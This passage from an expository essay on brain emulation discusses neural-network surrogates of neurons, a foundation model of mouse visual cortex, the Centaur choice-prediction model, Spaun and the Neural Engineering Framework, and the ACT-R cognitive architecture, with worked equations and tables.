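| 1 | 186 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 50 | 1.6 hours | 14 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 5,000 | 7.3 days | 15 minutes | 12 seconds |

For 5,000 cells, the surrogate is about 52,000 times faster than the simulation when it runs on a GPU and about 700 times faster on an ordinary processor, so the change of hardware accounts for a factor of about 75. Oláh and colleagues extrapolated some of the times, and the cells in this test were not connected to each other.

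The speed advantage grows with the number of cells because all cells of one type can share the same network, and GPUs are well suited to such regular arithmetic. For a single point neuron, the surrogate network offers little or no speedup. NEURON took 0.65 seconds, not counting an optional warm-up, and the surrogate took 0.72 seconds on a GPU.

Surrogates of this size would not make a human brain easy to simulate. Beniaguev's network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, according to *Parallel functional architectures*. If it uses each number for one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, it performs about 18 million operations in that time, while the five-compartment neuron in the estimates for a human emulation needs only 3,450. Replacing each of the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum with such a network would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 180 times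 the speed of El Capitan. A program could reduce this by skipping silent inputs. Even so, a surrogate saves computing only if it replaces something that needs more computing than it does, such as a neuron with hundreds of compartments.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a smaller surrogate network that copies a detailed cortical neuron. It can be smaller because its design already resembles a neuron. Its synapses have effects that fade over time, and its internal memory values fade slowly, so training doesn't have to discover these features. One version also groups the synapses into branches. The design is meant to help explain what a neuron computes more than how it does so.

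### Copies that run on their own output

Oláh's surrogate predicts the next voltage from the last 64 milliseconds of input and voltage. When the group supplied the true voltage at every step, the predictions for the pyramidal cell had a correlation of 0.999 with the original. But the true voltage isn't available in a real simulation, so the surrogate has to use its own earlier predictions. It then reproduced only 67% of the original's spikes, and 68% of the spikes it produced matched spikes in the original. The averages for a point neuron were better, at 91% and 84%.

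An error in the voltage can therefore affect later predictions. Even so, the copy of the point neuron kept a level accuracy over 25 seconds. The paper's reviewers asked how the copy of the pyramidal cell would perform after 5, 10 or 100 seconds, and whether it would need retraining with 2,000 or 20,000 synapses instead of 200. Beniaguev's network avoids part of the problem because it takes only the incoming spikes as input, not its own past voltage. But in a large network of such copies, a false spike from one cell becomes input to another.

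### Part of a mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modeled living tissue instead of a simulation. They showed videos to mice whose heads were held still but who could run on a treadmill. Excitatory neurons in the mice's visual cortex carried a protein that glows when the cells are active, and the researchers recorded this glow through a microscope. They captured six or seven images per second, enough to show changes in activity but not single spikes.

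The network has four parts. The first uses the mouse's eye position to calculate what the mouse is seeing. The second takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is. The third, the core, does most of the processing and has no parts that represent individual neurons. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's outputs at one place in the image.

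Wang and colleagues trained the core on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, they kept the core and fitted only the other three parts. They measured accuracy as a correlation, adjusted so that 1 is the best any model could do given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the model reached 0.65 for the typical neuron in every new mouse using less than 30 minutes of recordings. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

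They then tested the network on images unlike the natural videos used for training, including drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise patterns. For the stripes, it reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while a network without the shared core again needed over an hour. They also used simulated experiments to find the angle of lines and edges that each neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, this angle typically differed from the real neuron's preferred angle by 4 degrees. This is good evidence that the network learned something general about mouse vision, not just the statistics of its training videos.

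The network learned something about anatomy, though its training included no anatomical data. A simple classifier used each neuron's readout weights to predict which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to, and it was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Training a network to match outputs can therefore reveal some of the structure behind them, but the classifier still got most neurons wrong.

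Wang and colleagues say they have modelled only parts of the visual system, in animals that watched passively. A mouse looking for food may use its visual cortex differently. The model's readout neurons also have no connections to one another, so switching one off removes only its own prediction. In Shiu's fly model, by contrast, silencing a neuron can change the behaviour of the whole circuit. Researchers can therefore use the mouse network to study what a neuron responds to, but not which other neurons depend on it.

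### A person's choices

Centaur copies people at a much coarser level, by predicting what they choose. Binz and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and tuned it on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Given the instructions and what has happened so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. For people whose data were not used in training, it beat specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or added an option.

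Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. In a memory test, it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. When prompted to respond fast, it gave reaction times of about a millisecond, far quicker than any person's. It was trained to predict people's choices, without the limits of human memory or nerves. Like the language model trained on a diary, it can be very good at predicting people's behavior without sharing the causes of that behavior.

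Researchers can still use Centaur to estimate how people will choose in a new version of a familiar experiment. They should be much more careful about using it to predict how people would cope with too much information, because that depends on human limits that Centaur lacks.

### Why matching outputs does not fix the mechanism

A surrogate can match a neuron perfectly in training and still be wrong on other inputs. Suppose a neuron has two branches and fires if at least four spikes arrive together on the same branch. Someone trains a surrogate on recordings in which only one branch is active at a time. The surrogate learns a simpler rule and fires if at least four spikes arrive in total across both branches.

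| Spikes on A | Spikes on B | Neuron | Surrogate | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Silent | Fires | No |
| 3 | 3 | Silent | Fires | No |

The surrogate makes no errors in training, and a million more recordings of the same kind would not expose the difference, though recordings with both branches active would. But a real cell has thousands of synapses, and nobody can try every combination. Even 200 synapses, each either active or silent, allow about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs in a single millisecond.

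Surrogates can still work on new inputs. The 2021 version of Beniaguev's work reports that the network did well on inputs far outside its training range. In an earlier test on a single branch, a small network trained on random spikes correctly predicted the response to evenly spaced sequences, which would almost never have appeared in its training data. Varied training data helps because fewer wrong rules fit it. But people still have to test whether a surrogate handles each new type of input.

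The two rules also differ if someone changes the neuron. Suppose a drug makes branch A less sensitive, so that it needs six spikes instead of four. In the original, this changes one number. The surrogate has no threshold for branch A, so it has no corresponding number to change. Even a copy that gave the right output for every possible input could have this problem, because there are many ways to compute the same result.

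Lappalainen's fly networks showed that models of real brains have the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to narrow down the possible mechanisms by disturbing brains in controlled ways and observing the responses, instead of only recording normal activity. They also want brain emulations to pass such tests as well as predict activity.

### What replacement does to control

Changing a surrogate usually means retraining it. Oláh and colleagues changed the voltage at which a potassium channel opens in the original model, then ran that model to produce new training data. They froze most of the surrogate network and retrained its top layers on this data for 10 minutes. The retrained surrogates shifted in the right direction. This method is quick, but it works only if someone still has the original model and knows how to change it.

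Engineers can keep some direct control by combining the two approaches. The same group added a small hand-written layer on top of their surrogate, based on known equations for how neurons fire. The layer has five adjustable settings, compared with about two million numbers in the surrogate. Changing these settings immediately alters the cell's firing pattern without changing how the surrogate handles its synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a similar division for learning, in which only the input weights would change with experience and the deeper layers, which represent the cell's unchanging mechanisms, would stay fixed. They have not trained such a network.

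A surrogate does have one advantage over most trained networks, because the original serves as its specification. If the copy behaves oddly, an engineer can give the original the same input and compare the results. This is always possible when the original is a simulation, although running it for every input would cancel the gain in speed. It may not be possible if the original is living tissue. In one project, other researchers cut up the brain of a mouse that Wang's group had modelled, to map its connections, so new predictions about that animal can no longer be checked.

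Finding an error is also easier than finding its cause. The weights in the first layer of Beniaguev's network show which branches and moments matter for each unit, but the deeper layers mix these signals in ways that are hard to follow. An engineer can add the failed case to the training data and retrain the network. That may fix the case, but it can also change the copy's behaviour in other cases, so the engineer has to repeat the earlier tests.

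### Copying months of behaviour

If someone built a human emulation, they might try to make it run with less computation through distillation, which means training a smaller or faster network to reproduce what a larger one does. Copying the brain's behavior over a few seconds resembles the cases above, because its connections barely change in that time and the copy only has to reproduce a fixed response to recent input.

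A person learns, forgets and changes their mind over months. A copy would have to reproduce how experience changes the brain, and a small error in that process could affect everything the copy learns afterwards. Neither Beniaguev's nor Oláh's surrogates have been tested on this kind of change, because the simulated cells they copy do not learn.

The amount of training data depends on what the engineers can record. If they can copy each brain region separately, they can use its internal activity. At one spike per neuron per second, a whole brain produces 86 billion spikes per second. If they can record only behaviour, they get a few words and movements per second, which many different minds could produce. Even with full internal access, they need long runs to capture slow changes. At the corrected price of $50,000 an hour, running a human emulation in real time for six months would cost about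 $220 million and give one example of how one person can change in that time. If the emulation has feelings, someone would also have to live through those six months to produce the data.

Nobody knows how far distillation could reduce the computation an emulation needs, or whether the result would still be the same person after a year. Researchers could study a small version of the second question by adding plasticity to a model of a fly brain, training a surrogate network on the model's first few hours of activity, and checking whether the two still make similar choices after weeks of the same experience.

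## Spaun: the same model run with neurons and as ordinary mathematics

The builders of Spaun, a brain model from the University of Waterloo in Canada, first wrote equations for what each part of the model should do, whereas a surrogate has to learn from examples what a neuron or a brain region does. Software then calculated a network of spiking neurons that approximates Spaun's equations. The same software can also compute the equations directly, without neurons, so researchers can run one design both ways and compare the results.

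### One eye, one arm and eight tasks

Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, gave Spaun about 2.5 million spiking neurons. The Digital Brain has 34,000 times as many, but it performs no task. Spaun sees images of 28 by 28 pixels through an eye that cannot move, and writes its answers with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. An "A" followed by a digit tells it which of eight tasks to perform:

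| Code | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy a digit in the same handwriting | A slanted 7 gives a slanted 7 |
| A1 | Recognise a digit and write it in Spaun's own style | A slanted 7 gives a standard 7 |
| A2 | Find out which of three choices pays best | The best choice may change along the way |
| A3 | Repeat a list | 4 9 1 7 gives 4 9 1 7 |
| A4 | Count on from a number | Start at 2 and count 4, which gives 6 |
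| A5 | Answer a question about a list | The third number in 4 9 1 7 is 1 |
| A6 | Work out a rule from examples | 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 and 0 0 2 4 → 2 4, so 0 0 1 4 → 1 4 |
| A7 | Complete a puzzle | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? gives 5 |

Spaun can do the tasks in any order without anyone adjusting it in between. It recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. On the puzzles, Spaun scored 88% and people averaged 89%, but people solved five picture puzzles from an intelligence test, while Spaun solved versions made of digits. Spaun's score includes an adjustment for this difference.

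Spaun simulates individual neurons, but it doesn't emulate anyone's brain. Although its parts correspond to areas of the human brain, such as the visual cortex, its designers calculated the connections between neurons instead of measuring them. *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014) gives the number of connections as 60 billion, or 24,000 per neuron, more than twice as many as a human cortical neuron receives.

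### How a group of neurons holds a number

The method for calculating the connections is the Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published in 2003. *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework* (Stewart, 2012) describes it as a "neural compiler". An ordinary compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Similarly, a modeller specifies the neurons, the values they should represent and the functions they should compute, and the software solves for the connection strengths.

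A group of neurons represents a value x together. The value can be a single number or a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each neuron i responds to it with a firing rate

a_i = G_i[α_i (e_i · x) + b_i]

The encoder e_i is the direction in which x must change to make the neuron fire faster. When x is a single number, e_i is either +1 or −1, so some neurons fire faster as x rises and others as it falls. The gain α_i sets how strongly the neuron responds, b_i is a constant background current, and G_i converts the total current into a firing rate.

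To read the value back, the software multiplies each firing rate by a fixed weight, called a decoder, and adds up the results:

x̂ = Σ a_i d_i

It finds the decoders by trying many values of x, calculating how fast each neuron would fire, and choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error. *Floating-Point Multiplication Using Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) gives the solution as d = Γ⁻¹Υ. Γ measures how the firing rates of each pair of neurons vary together, and Υ measures how each neuron's rate varies with the target value. If the modeller wants x² instead of x, only Υ changes. The same neurons then get a second set of decoders, and other parts of the network can use either set.

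Four idealised neurons can show this. Neuron A fires at 100x spikes per second when x is positive and is otherwise silent. Neuron B fires at −100x when x is negative and is otherwise silent. Neuron C fires at 100(x − 0.5) when x is above 0.5, and neuron D is its mirror image for negative values. With decoders of 0.01 for A, −0.01 for B and zero for the others, the weighted sum of the firing rates is exactly x. To approximate x² from A and B alone, the best decoder for each is 0.0075. With all four neurons, the best decoders are 0.0039 for A and B and 0.0114 for C and D.

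| x | Exact x² | Decoded from A and B | Decoded from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Typical error from −1 to 1 | | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The error falls because neurons that start firing at different values let the sum bend in more places. Spikes add another error because they arrive one at a time, and the firing rate is only their average. To reduce this error, the software smooths each neuron's spikes over time before weighting them. Fluctuations in different neurons also partly cancel out. In 2016, Nicola, Tripp and Scott derived a formula for decoders whose mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N neurons. At that rate, halving the typical error takes four times as many neurons.

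### From decoders to connections

A connection between two groups has to decode a value from the first group and encode it in the second. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j combines the two steps:

w_ij = α_j (e_j · d_i)

Suppose neuron C sends x² to a neuron with an encoder of −1 and a gain of 2. The connection strength is 2 × (−1) × 0.0114, or about −0.023, so C inhibits that neuron.

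Nengo's *The NEF algorithm*, a tutorial for the software used to build Spaun, carries out the whole procedure in a short program. Fifty neurons represent a slowly varying number x, and 40 others receive its square through 2,000 calculated connections. The table compares the tutorial's printed output with the exact answer:

| Time in seconds | Exact x² | Exact x² 0.2 seconds earlier | Output of the neurons |
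|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Most of the difference from the exact answer is delay, because the program smooths the spikes twice, with a time constant of 0.1 seconds each time. Apart from this delay, the output is within 0.05 of the right value.

Nengo rarely stores the full set of connection strengths. Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues (2014) explain in *Nengo* that it stores the decoders and encoders separately. To connect two groups of 1,000 neurons that each represent a single number, it stores 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Even when Nengo simulates every neuron, it therefore passes decoded values between groups, which gives the same result as simulating separate synapses but takes far less computation.

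The framework can also produce memory. If a group's connections feed its decoded value back to the same group, the neurons keep one another active and hold the value after the input ends. Small decoding errors accumulate, so the stored value slowly drifts.

### Concepts as vectors

The Neural Engineering Framework describes how neurons could compute something, but not what a brain computes. For that, *BioSpaun* (2016), a paper on a later version of the model, uses the semantic pointer architecture, which represents concepts as vectors. A semantic pointer is a compressed vector that keeps the main features of something larger, such as an image. Spaun's visual system, for example, reduces an image of 784 pixels to a much shorter vector. Another vector represents the concept TWO, however the digit is handwritten. Researchers have encoded 114,000 concepts from a dictionary-like database this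 way.

To remember a list, Spaun has to store which digit was in which position. It does this by binding, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. The operation is circular convolution, which Gosmann and Eliasmith (2017), in *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator*, write as

u_i = Σ_j v_j · w_(i−j) mod n

Here n is the length of the vectors. "Mod n" means that the positions wrap around, so the last entry comes just before the first.

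As a small example, let TWO be (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and SEVEN be (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the first position be (1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves a vector unchanged under convolution, and the second (0, 1, 0, 0), which moves every entry one place to the right. The memory of the list "2, 7" is the sum of the two bound pairs:

(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) + (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) = (1.6, 0.6, 0, 0.6)

To recall the second item, the model undoes the second position by moving every entry one place to the left, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.6, 1.6). It then compares the result with each known concept by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. SEVEN scores 1.64 and TWO scores 0.48, so the answer is 7. The scores would be 1 and 0 if the other item were not still mixed into the sum. Longer vectors reduce this interference because unrelated vectors overlap less, while longer lists increase it.

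Bekolay and colleagues say that a significant portion of Spaun's neurons perform this one operation.

### From a list of digits to a written answer

The list task uses all these parts. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. Suppose the list is 4 9 1 7:

1. Spaun sees "A" and "3". Its basal ganglia, which in a real brain help to select actions, put the network into a state for storing a list.
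2. Spaun sees a 4. The visual system compresses the image, and another group of neurons turns the result into the vector for the concept FOUR.
3. The network binds FOUR to the first position and adds the result to a working memory in the model's prefrontal cortex. It then does the same for 9, 1 and 7 with the next positions.
4. Spaun sees a question mark. The basal ganglia change which parts of the network can send information to which others, and recall begins.
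5. The network extracts the first item from the memory, converts the concept into a general command for writing a 4, and turns the command into forces at the arm's joints.
6. It repeats the previous step for each remaining position.

Researchers can watch this happen as numbers or words. They decode the spikes in the memory area and compare the result with the known concepts to see the list Spaun currently holds. The model doesn't use these comparisons, so they don't affect what it does.

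### Two hours for one second

The original Spaun took two hours to simulate one second, according to Gosmann and Eliasmith, so it ran 7,200 times slower than real time. Showing it the four-digit list, with its task code, brackets and question mark, takes 2.7 simulated seconds, or more than five hours of computing. Eliasmith and colleagues tested 40 copies on each of four list lengths. At that speed, one computer running the copies one after another would need around six weeks just to show them the lists.

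In 2017 Gosmann and Eliasmith timed a newer version with almost four million neurons on a computer with two four-core processors and one GPU. They ran it with neurons and in Nengo's direct mode, which replaces each group of neurons with the function it approximates. The table gives the slowdown factors:

| Software and hardware | With neurons | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Nengo, ordinary processors | 8,926 | 7,723 |
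| Nengo with merged operations, ordinary processors | 1,886 | 1,800 |
| Nengo-OCL, ordinary processors | 286 | 4,046 |
| Nengo-OCL, GPU | 66 | 2,607 |

Removing four million neurons barely sped up the standard program and made Nengo-OCL many times slower. The fastest run with neurons was 27 times faster than the fastest run without them. The neurons don't account for most of the computing time here. The standard program divides Spaun into about a million small operations and goes through them one by one in Python, a slow language. Most of these operations remain when the neurons are removed. Merging similar operations cut their number to 161,000 and made the version with neurons almost five times faster.

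Nengo-OCL simulates neurons quickly because they all follow the same equation, which lets it update them in large batches. In direct mode, each connection may have a different function written in Python, which the GPU cannot run.

Direct mode did save time in a smaller test. A network that convolves vectors of 500 numbers, with 500 neurons for each number, took 52 seconds to simulate one second with merged operations and 22 seconds in direct mode. A program written for the equations from the start could probably be much faster still. The convolution formula needs 250,000 multiplications per step, which a standard shortcut reduces to tens of thousands. The neural version updates 250,000 neurons per step, with several operations for each.

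### What direct mode gains

Direct mode is mainly useful for finding faults. If Spaun writes the wrong digit, an engineer can run the same input without neurons. If the error remains, the equations are probably wrong. If it disappears, the equations may be fine and the neurons may be approximating them badly, so adding neurons could help. The engineer can then replace one group of neurons at a time with its equations to find the source. This would be impossible in the Digital Brain, because nobody has an equation for what each part is supposed to do.

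Direct mode also shortens the preparation. Nengo took 577 seconds to build Spaun without neurons and 1,760 seconds with them, before any optimisation.

### What it loses

Some models stop working without neurons. *Problem with "direct mode"* (Rasmussen, 2015), a reply on Nengo's mailing list by one of Spaun's developers, explains a fault in a user's model. The model contained gates, which are groups of neurons that the basal ganglia can silence to stop information from passing. In direct mode, where equations replace the neurons, the gates stayed open. A neuron falls silent when its input is below its threshold, but an equation for the value that the group represents has no threshold. Rasmussen's solution was to keep the neurons in the gates and use equations elsewhere.

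The gate did something that was missing from its equation, and Spaun also depends on its basal ganglia to control the flow of information. Gosmann and Eliasmith warn that a model can behave significantly differently in direct mode than it does with neurons. They report how long Spaun takes to run in direct mode, but not whether it still gives the right answers.

Neurons also limit how large a value can become, because they can fire only so fast. Nengo's documentation warns that groups with feedback can easily diverge in direct mode, which lacks this limit. For example, if a memory feeds back 1% too much at every one-millisecond step, its value grows about 21,000-fold in one second. With neurons, the value would level off once they reached their maximum firing rates.

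The same limits may contribute to Spaun's human-like mistakes. When repeating a list, Spaun, like people, usually remembers the first and last items best. Eliasmith and colleagues compared its accuracy at each position with results from a human experiment, and 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. The match is good but not complete, because a perfect model would be expected to miss only about one, or somewhat more given that the human averages are uncertain too.

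Direct mode would remove only some of these mistakes. It would eliminate the noise from spikes and the limit on firing rates, but interference between stored items comes from the convolution and would remain even with exact arithmetic. Eliasmith and colleagues tested only the version with neurons, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes to the pattern.

Direct mode also removes most differences between copies of Spaun. Each new copy draws its neurons' properties at random, so 40 copies differ from one another somewhat as 40 people do. Without neurons, copies with the same concept vectors would give the same answers to the same images.

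Direct mode also has no neurons to damage, so a researcher would have to decide in advance what the damage does and write it into the equation. When the model runs with neurons, the effect follows from the lost neuron's place in the group. If neuron C in the earlier example dies, the decoded square of 1 drops from 0.96 to 0.39, while the square of 0.4 stays the same, so the damage affects only large values. In the university's 2012 announcement, *Waterloo researchers create world's largest functioning model of the brain*, Eliasmith said that related models had reproduced how the loss of neurons with age lowers scores on cognitive tests. An equation without neurons could be written to produce the same decline, but it could not explain how losing neurons causes it.

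### How predictable Spaun is

Because the designers specified what each part does, they can predict much of Spaun's behaviour before running it. They know that it will try to repeat a list after "A3", and that it cannot write a letter because it has no concept for letters. They can also read its internal state more easily than that of most networks. *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource* (2019) explains that the framework fixes in advance how each neuron responds to the represented value, and that calculating the connections doesn't change this. Researchers can therefore interpret the activity of a group of neurons at any point in the simulation. In an ordinary network with many layers, training can change what every unit responds to.

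Repeating a run is easy too. Nengo builds the same network every time if the user fixes the starting number for its random choices.

The specification covers what each part of Spaun should compute, but not how well the neurons compute it or how errors build up when the parts work together. The designers had to run the model to learn how often it would forget the fifth item in a list. The model also reproduced human reaction times in counting and produced a new prediction about how people answer questions about lists. These results make Spaun useful to psychologists, but they also mean that its behaviour isn't fully predictable from its design.

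### The objection that the designers did the work

Spaun learns very little. Its connections change only in the task with three choices. In the two tasks that involve finding a rule, it stores what it has worked out as a pattern of activity. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn a completely new task and that it explains little about how a brain develops. To make it subtract, someone would have to design that ability and add it. One could therefore argue that Spaun's intelligence belongs mostly to its designers, and that the neurons are only an unusual way to run their program.

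Eliasmith and colleagues reply that no part serves only one task. The memory that stores a list, for example, also helps answer questions and solve puzzles. They say a biologically plausible rule could learn the connections, and that they calculated them only because doing so was more efficient. They also took the four settings that govern the timing of Spaun's responses from biological measurements, without adjusting them to fit human behaviour. Bekolay and colleagues add that simulations built from biological data alone have so far not produced cognition.

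The reply about shared parts is convincing, because eight separate programs would not predict how one memory limits several tasks. The reply about learning is weaker, because even if the connections were learned, someone would still have to specify what each group should compute, which is the work critics say the designers did. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026), which uses Nengo to model how people store and retrieve words, explicitly distinguishes calculating the connections from learning word associations through experience.

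Later versions have mostly made Spaun larger or more detailed. *BioSpaun* uses more complex neurons, and *A Novel Robotic Controller Using Neural Engineering Framework-Based Spiking Neural Networks* calls Spaun 2.0 the largest functional brain model. More neurons or more realistic ones can improve how well the model approximates its functions, but the designers still have to supply those functions.

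Engineers can swap Spaun's neurons for equations because they had the equations first, which limits what we can learn from Spaun about replacing parts of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring what a real circuit does from its structure an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, engineers who want to replace part of a copied brain will have to guess that part's function or fit a surrogate to its activity.

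## Agents assembled from software modules modelled on human cognition

Spaun's designers had to write down what each part of a mind should do before they could build it from simulated neurons. Many psychologists skip the neurons and run this kind of description directly as software, called a cognitive architecture, whose modules work together under fixed rules. People can read the rules and predict some of the behaviour with a calculator. Developers have since arranged AI agents in a similar way, but with a trained language model choosing the actions. They can specify, record and replace most parts of such an agent, but they can't look up why the language model made a particular choice.

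### Modules, buffers and rules

ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is "arguably the most successful cognitive architecture in existence", according to *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026). *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version with separate modules for different kinds of information. Each module shares its results through a buffer, which holds one chunk of knowledge at a time, such as the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. The memory module can search many facts at once, but the rest of the system can access only the one it retrieves.

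| Part | What it contributes | Brain region assigned in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal module | The current aim and the place reached in the task | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Declarative memory | One retrieved fact | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Visual modules | Where an object is, and what it is | The brain's "where" and "what" visual pathways |
| Manual module | Commands to the hands | Motor and somatosensory cortex |
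| Rule system | The choice of what to do next | Basal ganglia and thalamus |

The rule system consists of production rules. Each has the form "if the buffers contain this pattern, then make these changes". Adding two numbers takes at least two of them:

1. The goal buffer holds the task "add 3 and 4". A rule matches this pattern and asks the memory module for a fact about 3 and 4.
2. The memory module finds "3 + 4 = 7" and puts it in its buffer.
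3. Another rule matches the goal together with the retrieved fact, and tells the manual module to press the 7 key.

A rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire, a minimum that several other architectures also use. Only one rule can fire at a time, though the modules run in parallel. One simulated second involves at most 20 rule firings, whereas a typical neuron-level simulation updates every neuron 10,000 times. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle for this kind of model.

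Restricting the system to one rule at a time leads to testable predictions. In one experiment, people took 445 milliseconds on average to name the pitch of a tone aloud, and 279 milliseconds to press a key showing the position of a symbol. When they did both tasks at once, the times rose only slightly, to 456 and 283 milliseconds. In the ACT-R model of the experiment, each task needs the rule system for only 50 milliseconds. The two requests rarely collide because a tone takes longer to detect than a position. For well-practised tasks that use different senses and muscles, the architecture limits the delay from a collision to 50 milliseconds. A later study found some interference within this limit, but the researchers thought a delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds more likely.

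The matching of modules to brain regions is a less settled part of the theory. Anderson, Fincham and colleagues (2008), in *A central circuit of the mind*, linked the goal module to the anterior cingulate cortex instead, and linked the posterior parietal cortex to an additional module that holds the current picture of a problem. Such links let researchers test a model against brain scans as well as response times. For example, Anderson and Qin (2008), in *Using Brain Imaging to Extract the Structure of Complex Events*, fitted a model to the timing of mental calculations that lasted about two minutes. They then used the model to predict activity in six brain regions, and confirmed the predictions in some of them.

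### Working out a recall time by hand

In ACT-R, how easily the system can recall a fact depends on the fact's activation A:

A = B + Σ W_j S_j

B = ln(Σ t_k^(−d))

B reflects past use of the fact. Each t_k is the number of seconds since one of those uses, and d sets how fast the effect of that use fades. Modellers normally set d to 0.5. The sum in the first line represents the context's contribution, where W_j is the attention given to item j and S_j is the strength of that item's link to the fact.

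Suppose someone has just learned a door code and used it 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, and nothing in the context helps. Then

A = ln(1 + 0.316 + 0.1) = ln 1.416 ≈ 0.35

The most recent use supplies about 70% of the total inside the logarithm. The time needed to recall the code is F · e^(−A), where F depends on the threshold τ, the minimum activation needed to recall a fact. Across earlier models, Anderson and colleagues found that F is roughly 0.35 · e^τ seconds. (This constant resembles the activation only by coincidence.) With a threshold of zero, the recall time is 0.35 / 1.416, or about 0.25 seconds. One rule must request the code and another must use it, which adds 0.1 seconds.

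Activation also fluctuates at random, so recall sometimes fails. The probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

where s is the amount of noise, typically 0.4. The chance of remembering the door code then changes as follows:

| Situation | Activation | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.35 | 70% |
| 10 seconds later, without further use | −0.48 | 23% |
| 100 seconds later, without further use | −1.33 | 4% |
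| 1 second after using the code once more | 0.75 | 87% |

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold, which is less certain than the rest of the calculation. If the threshold is −1 instead of zero, the initial recall time falls to 0.09 seconds and the chance of success rises to 97%. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has varied substantially from model to model. The equations are therefore more convincing when they predict how several measurements relate than when they predict a single time.

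A 1985 memory experiment tested such a pattern by having people practise recognising sentences like "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. If a word appears in three sentences instead of one, its link to each is weaker by ln 3, or about 1.1. If both the person and the place appear in three, and each of the sentence's three main words gets a third of the attention, the sentence's activation falls by 0.73. Recall should then take e^0.73, or 2.1, times as long. Practice raises activation by half the logarithm of the number of uses, so four times as much practice should halve the recall time.

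The model followed the measured times closely, with a correlation of 0.986. Anderson and colleagues fitted only two numbers to these data: 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and responding, and 890 milliseconds for F. Changing either would shift or stretch the predicted times without affecting the correlation, so the fitting does not explain why it is so high.

### How predictable a written architecture is

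When several rules match the buffers, ACT-R compares their utilities:

utility = P · G − C

A rule's utility is PG − C, where P is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost of getting there. Suppose the goal is worth 20. One rule works 90% of the time at a cost of 2, so its utility is 16. Another works 80% of the time at a cost of 1, so its utility is 15. With the usual amount of noise, the system picks the first rule 88% of the time.

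Even a full specification of the agent gives only the probability of an action. But an engineer can see exactly where that probability comes from. An estimate of 90%, for example, might come from 18 recorded successes and two failures, and someone who thinks it is wrong can reset those counts without changing the rest of the system.

People can also analyse the rules without running them. A set of rules is confluent if the final result doesn't depend on which of several competing rules fires first. *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (2017) presents a mathematical method for determining whether a model's rules are confluent. No comparable method exists for the billions of weights in a language model.

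Developers can easily add a module as long as it communicates through buffers. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) notes that more fundamental changes, such as replacing the method for choosing between competing rules, require altering the architecture itself.

Someone also has to supply the knowledge for each task. ACT-R's visual modules represent what a person pays attention to but not how the brain turns light into objects, so the system would not recognise a face in a photograph. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024), a guide for modellers, counts dozens of adjustable parameters besides the few commonly used ones, so predictions made with standard values are better evidence than fits made once the results are known.

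Soar, the best-known alternative, grew out of the psychologist Allen Newell's argument that one system should explain the whole mind. Soar has a similar 50-millisecond cycle but can fire several rules at once. In 2017 researchers behind several such systems proposed a Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what they agree on. Its five main parts are working memory, perception, action, declarative memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. *The Computational Mechanisms of Detached Mindfulness* (2024) lists the same five as necessary for human intelligence.

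### The same arrangement around a language model

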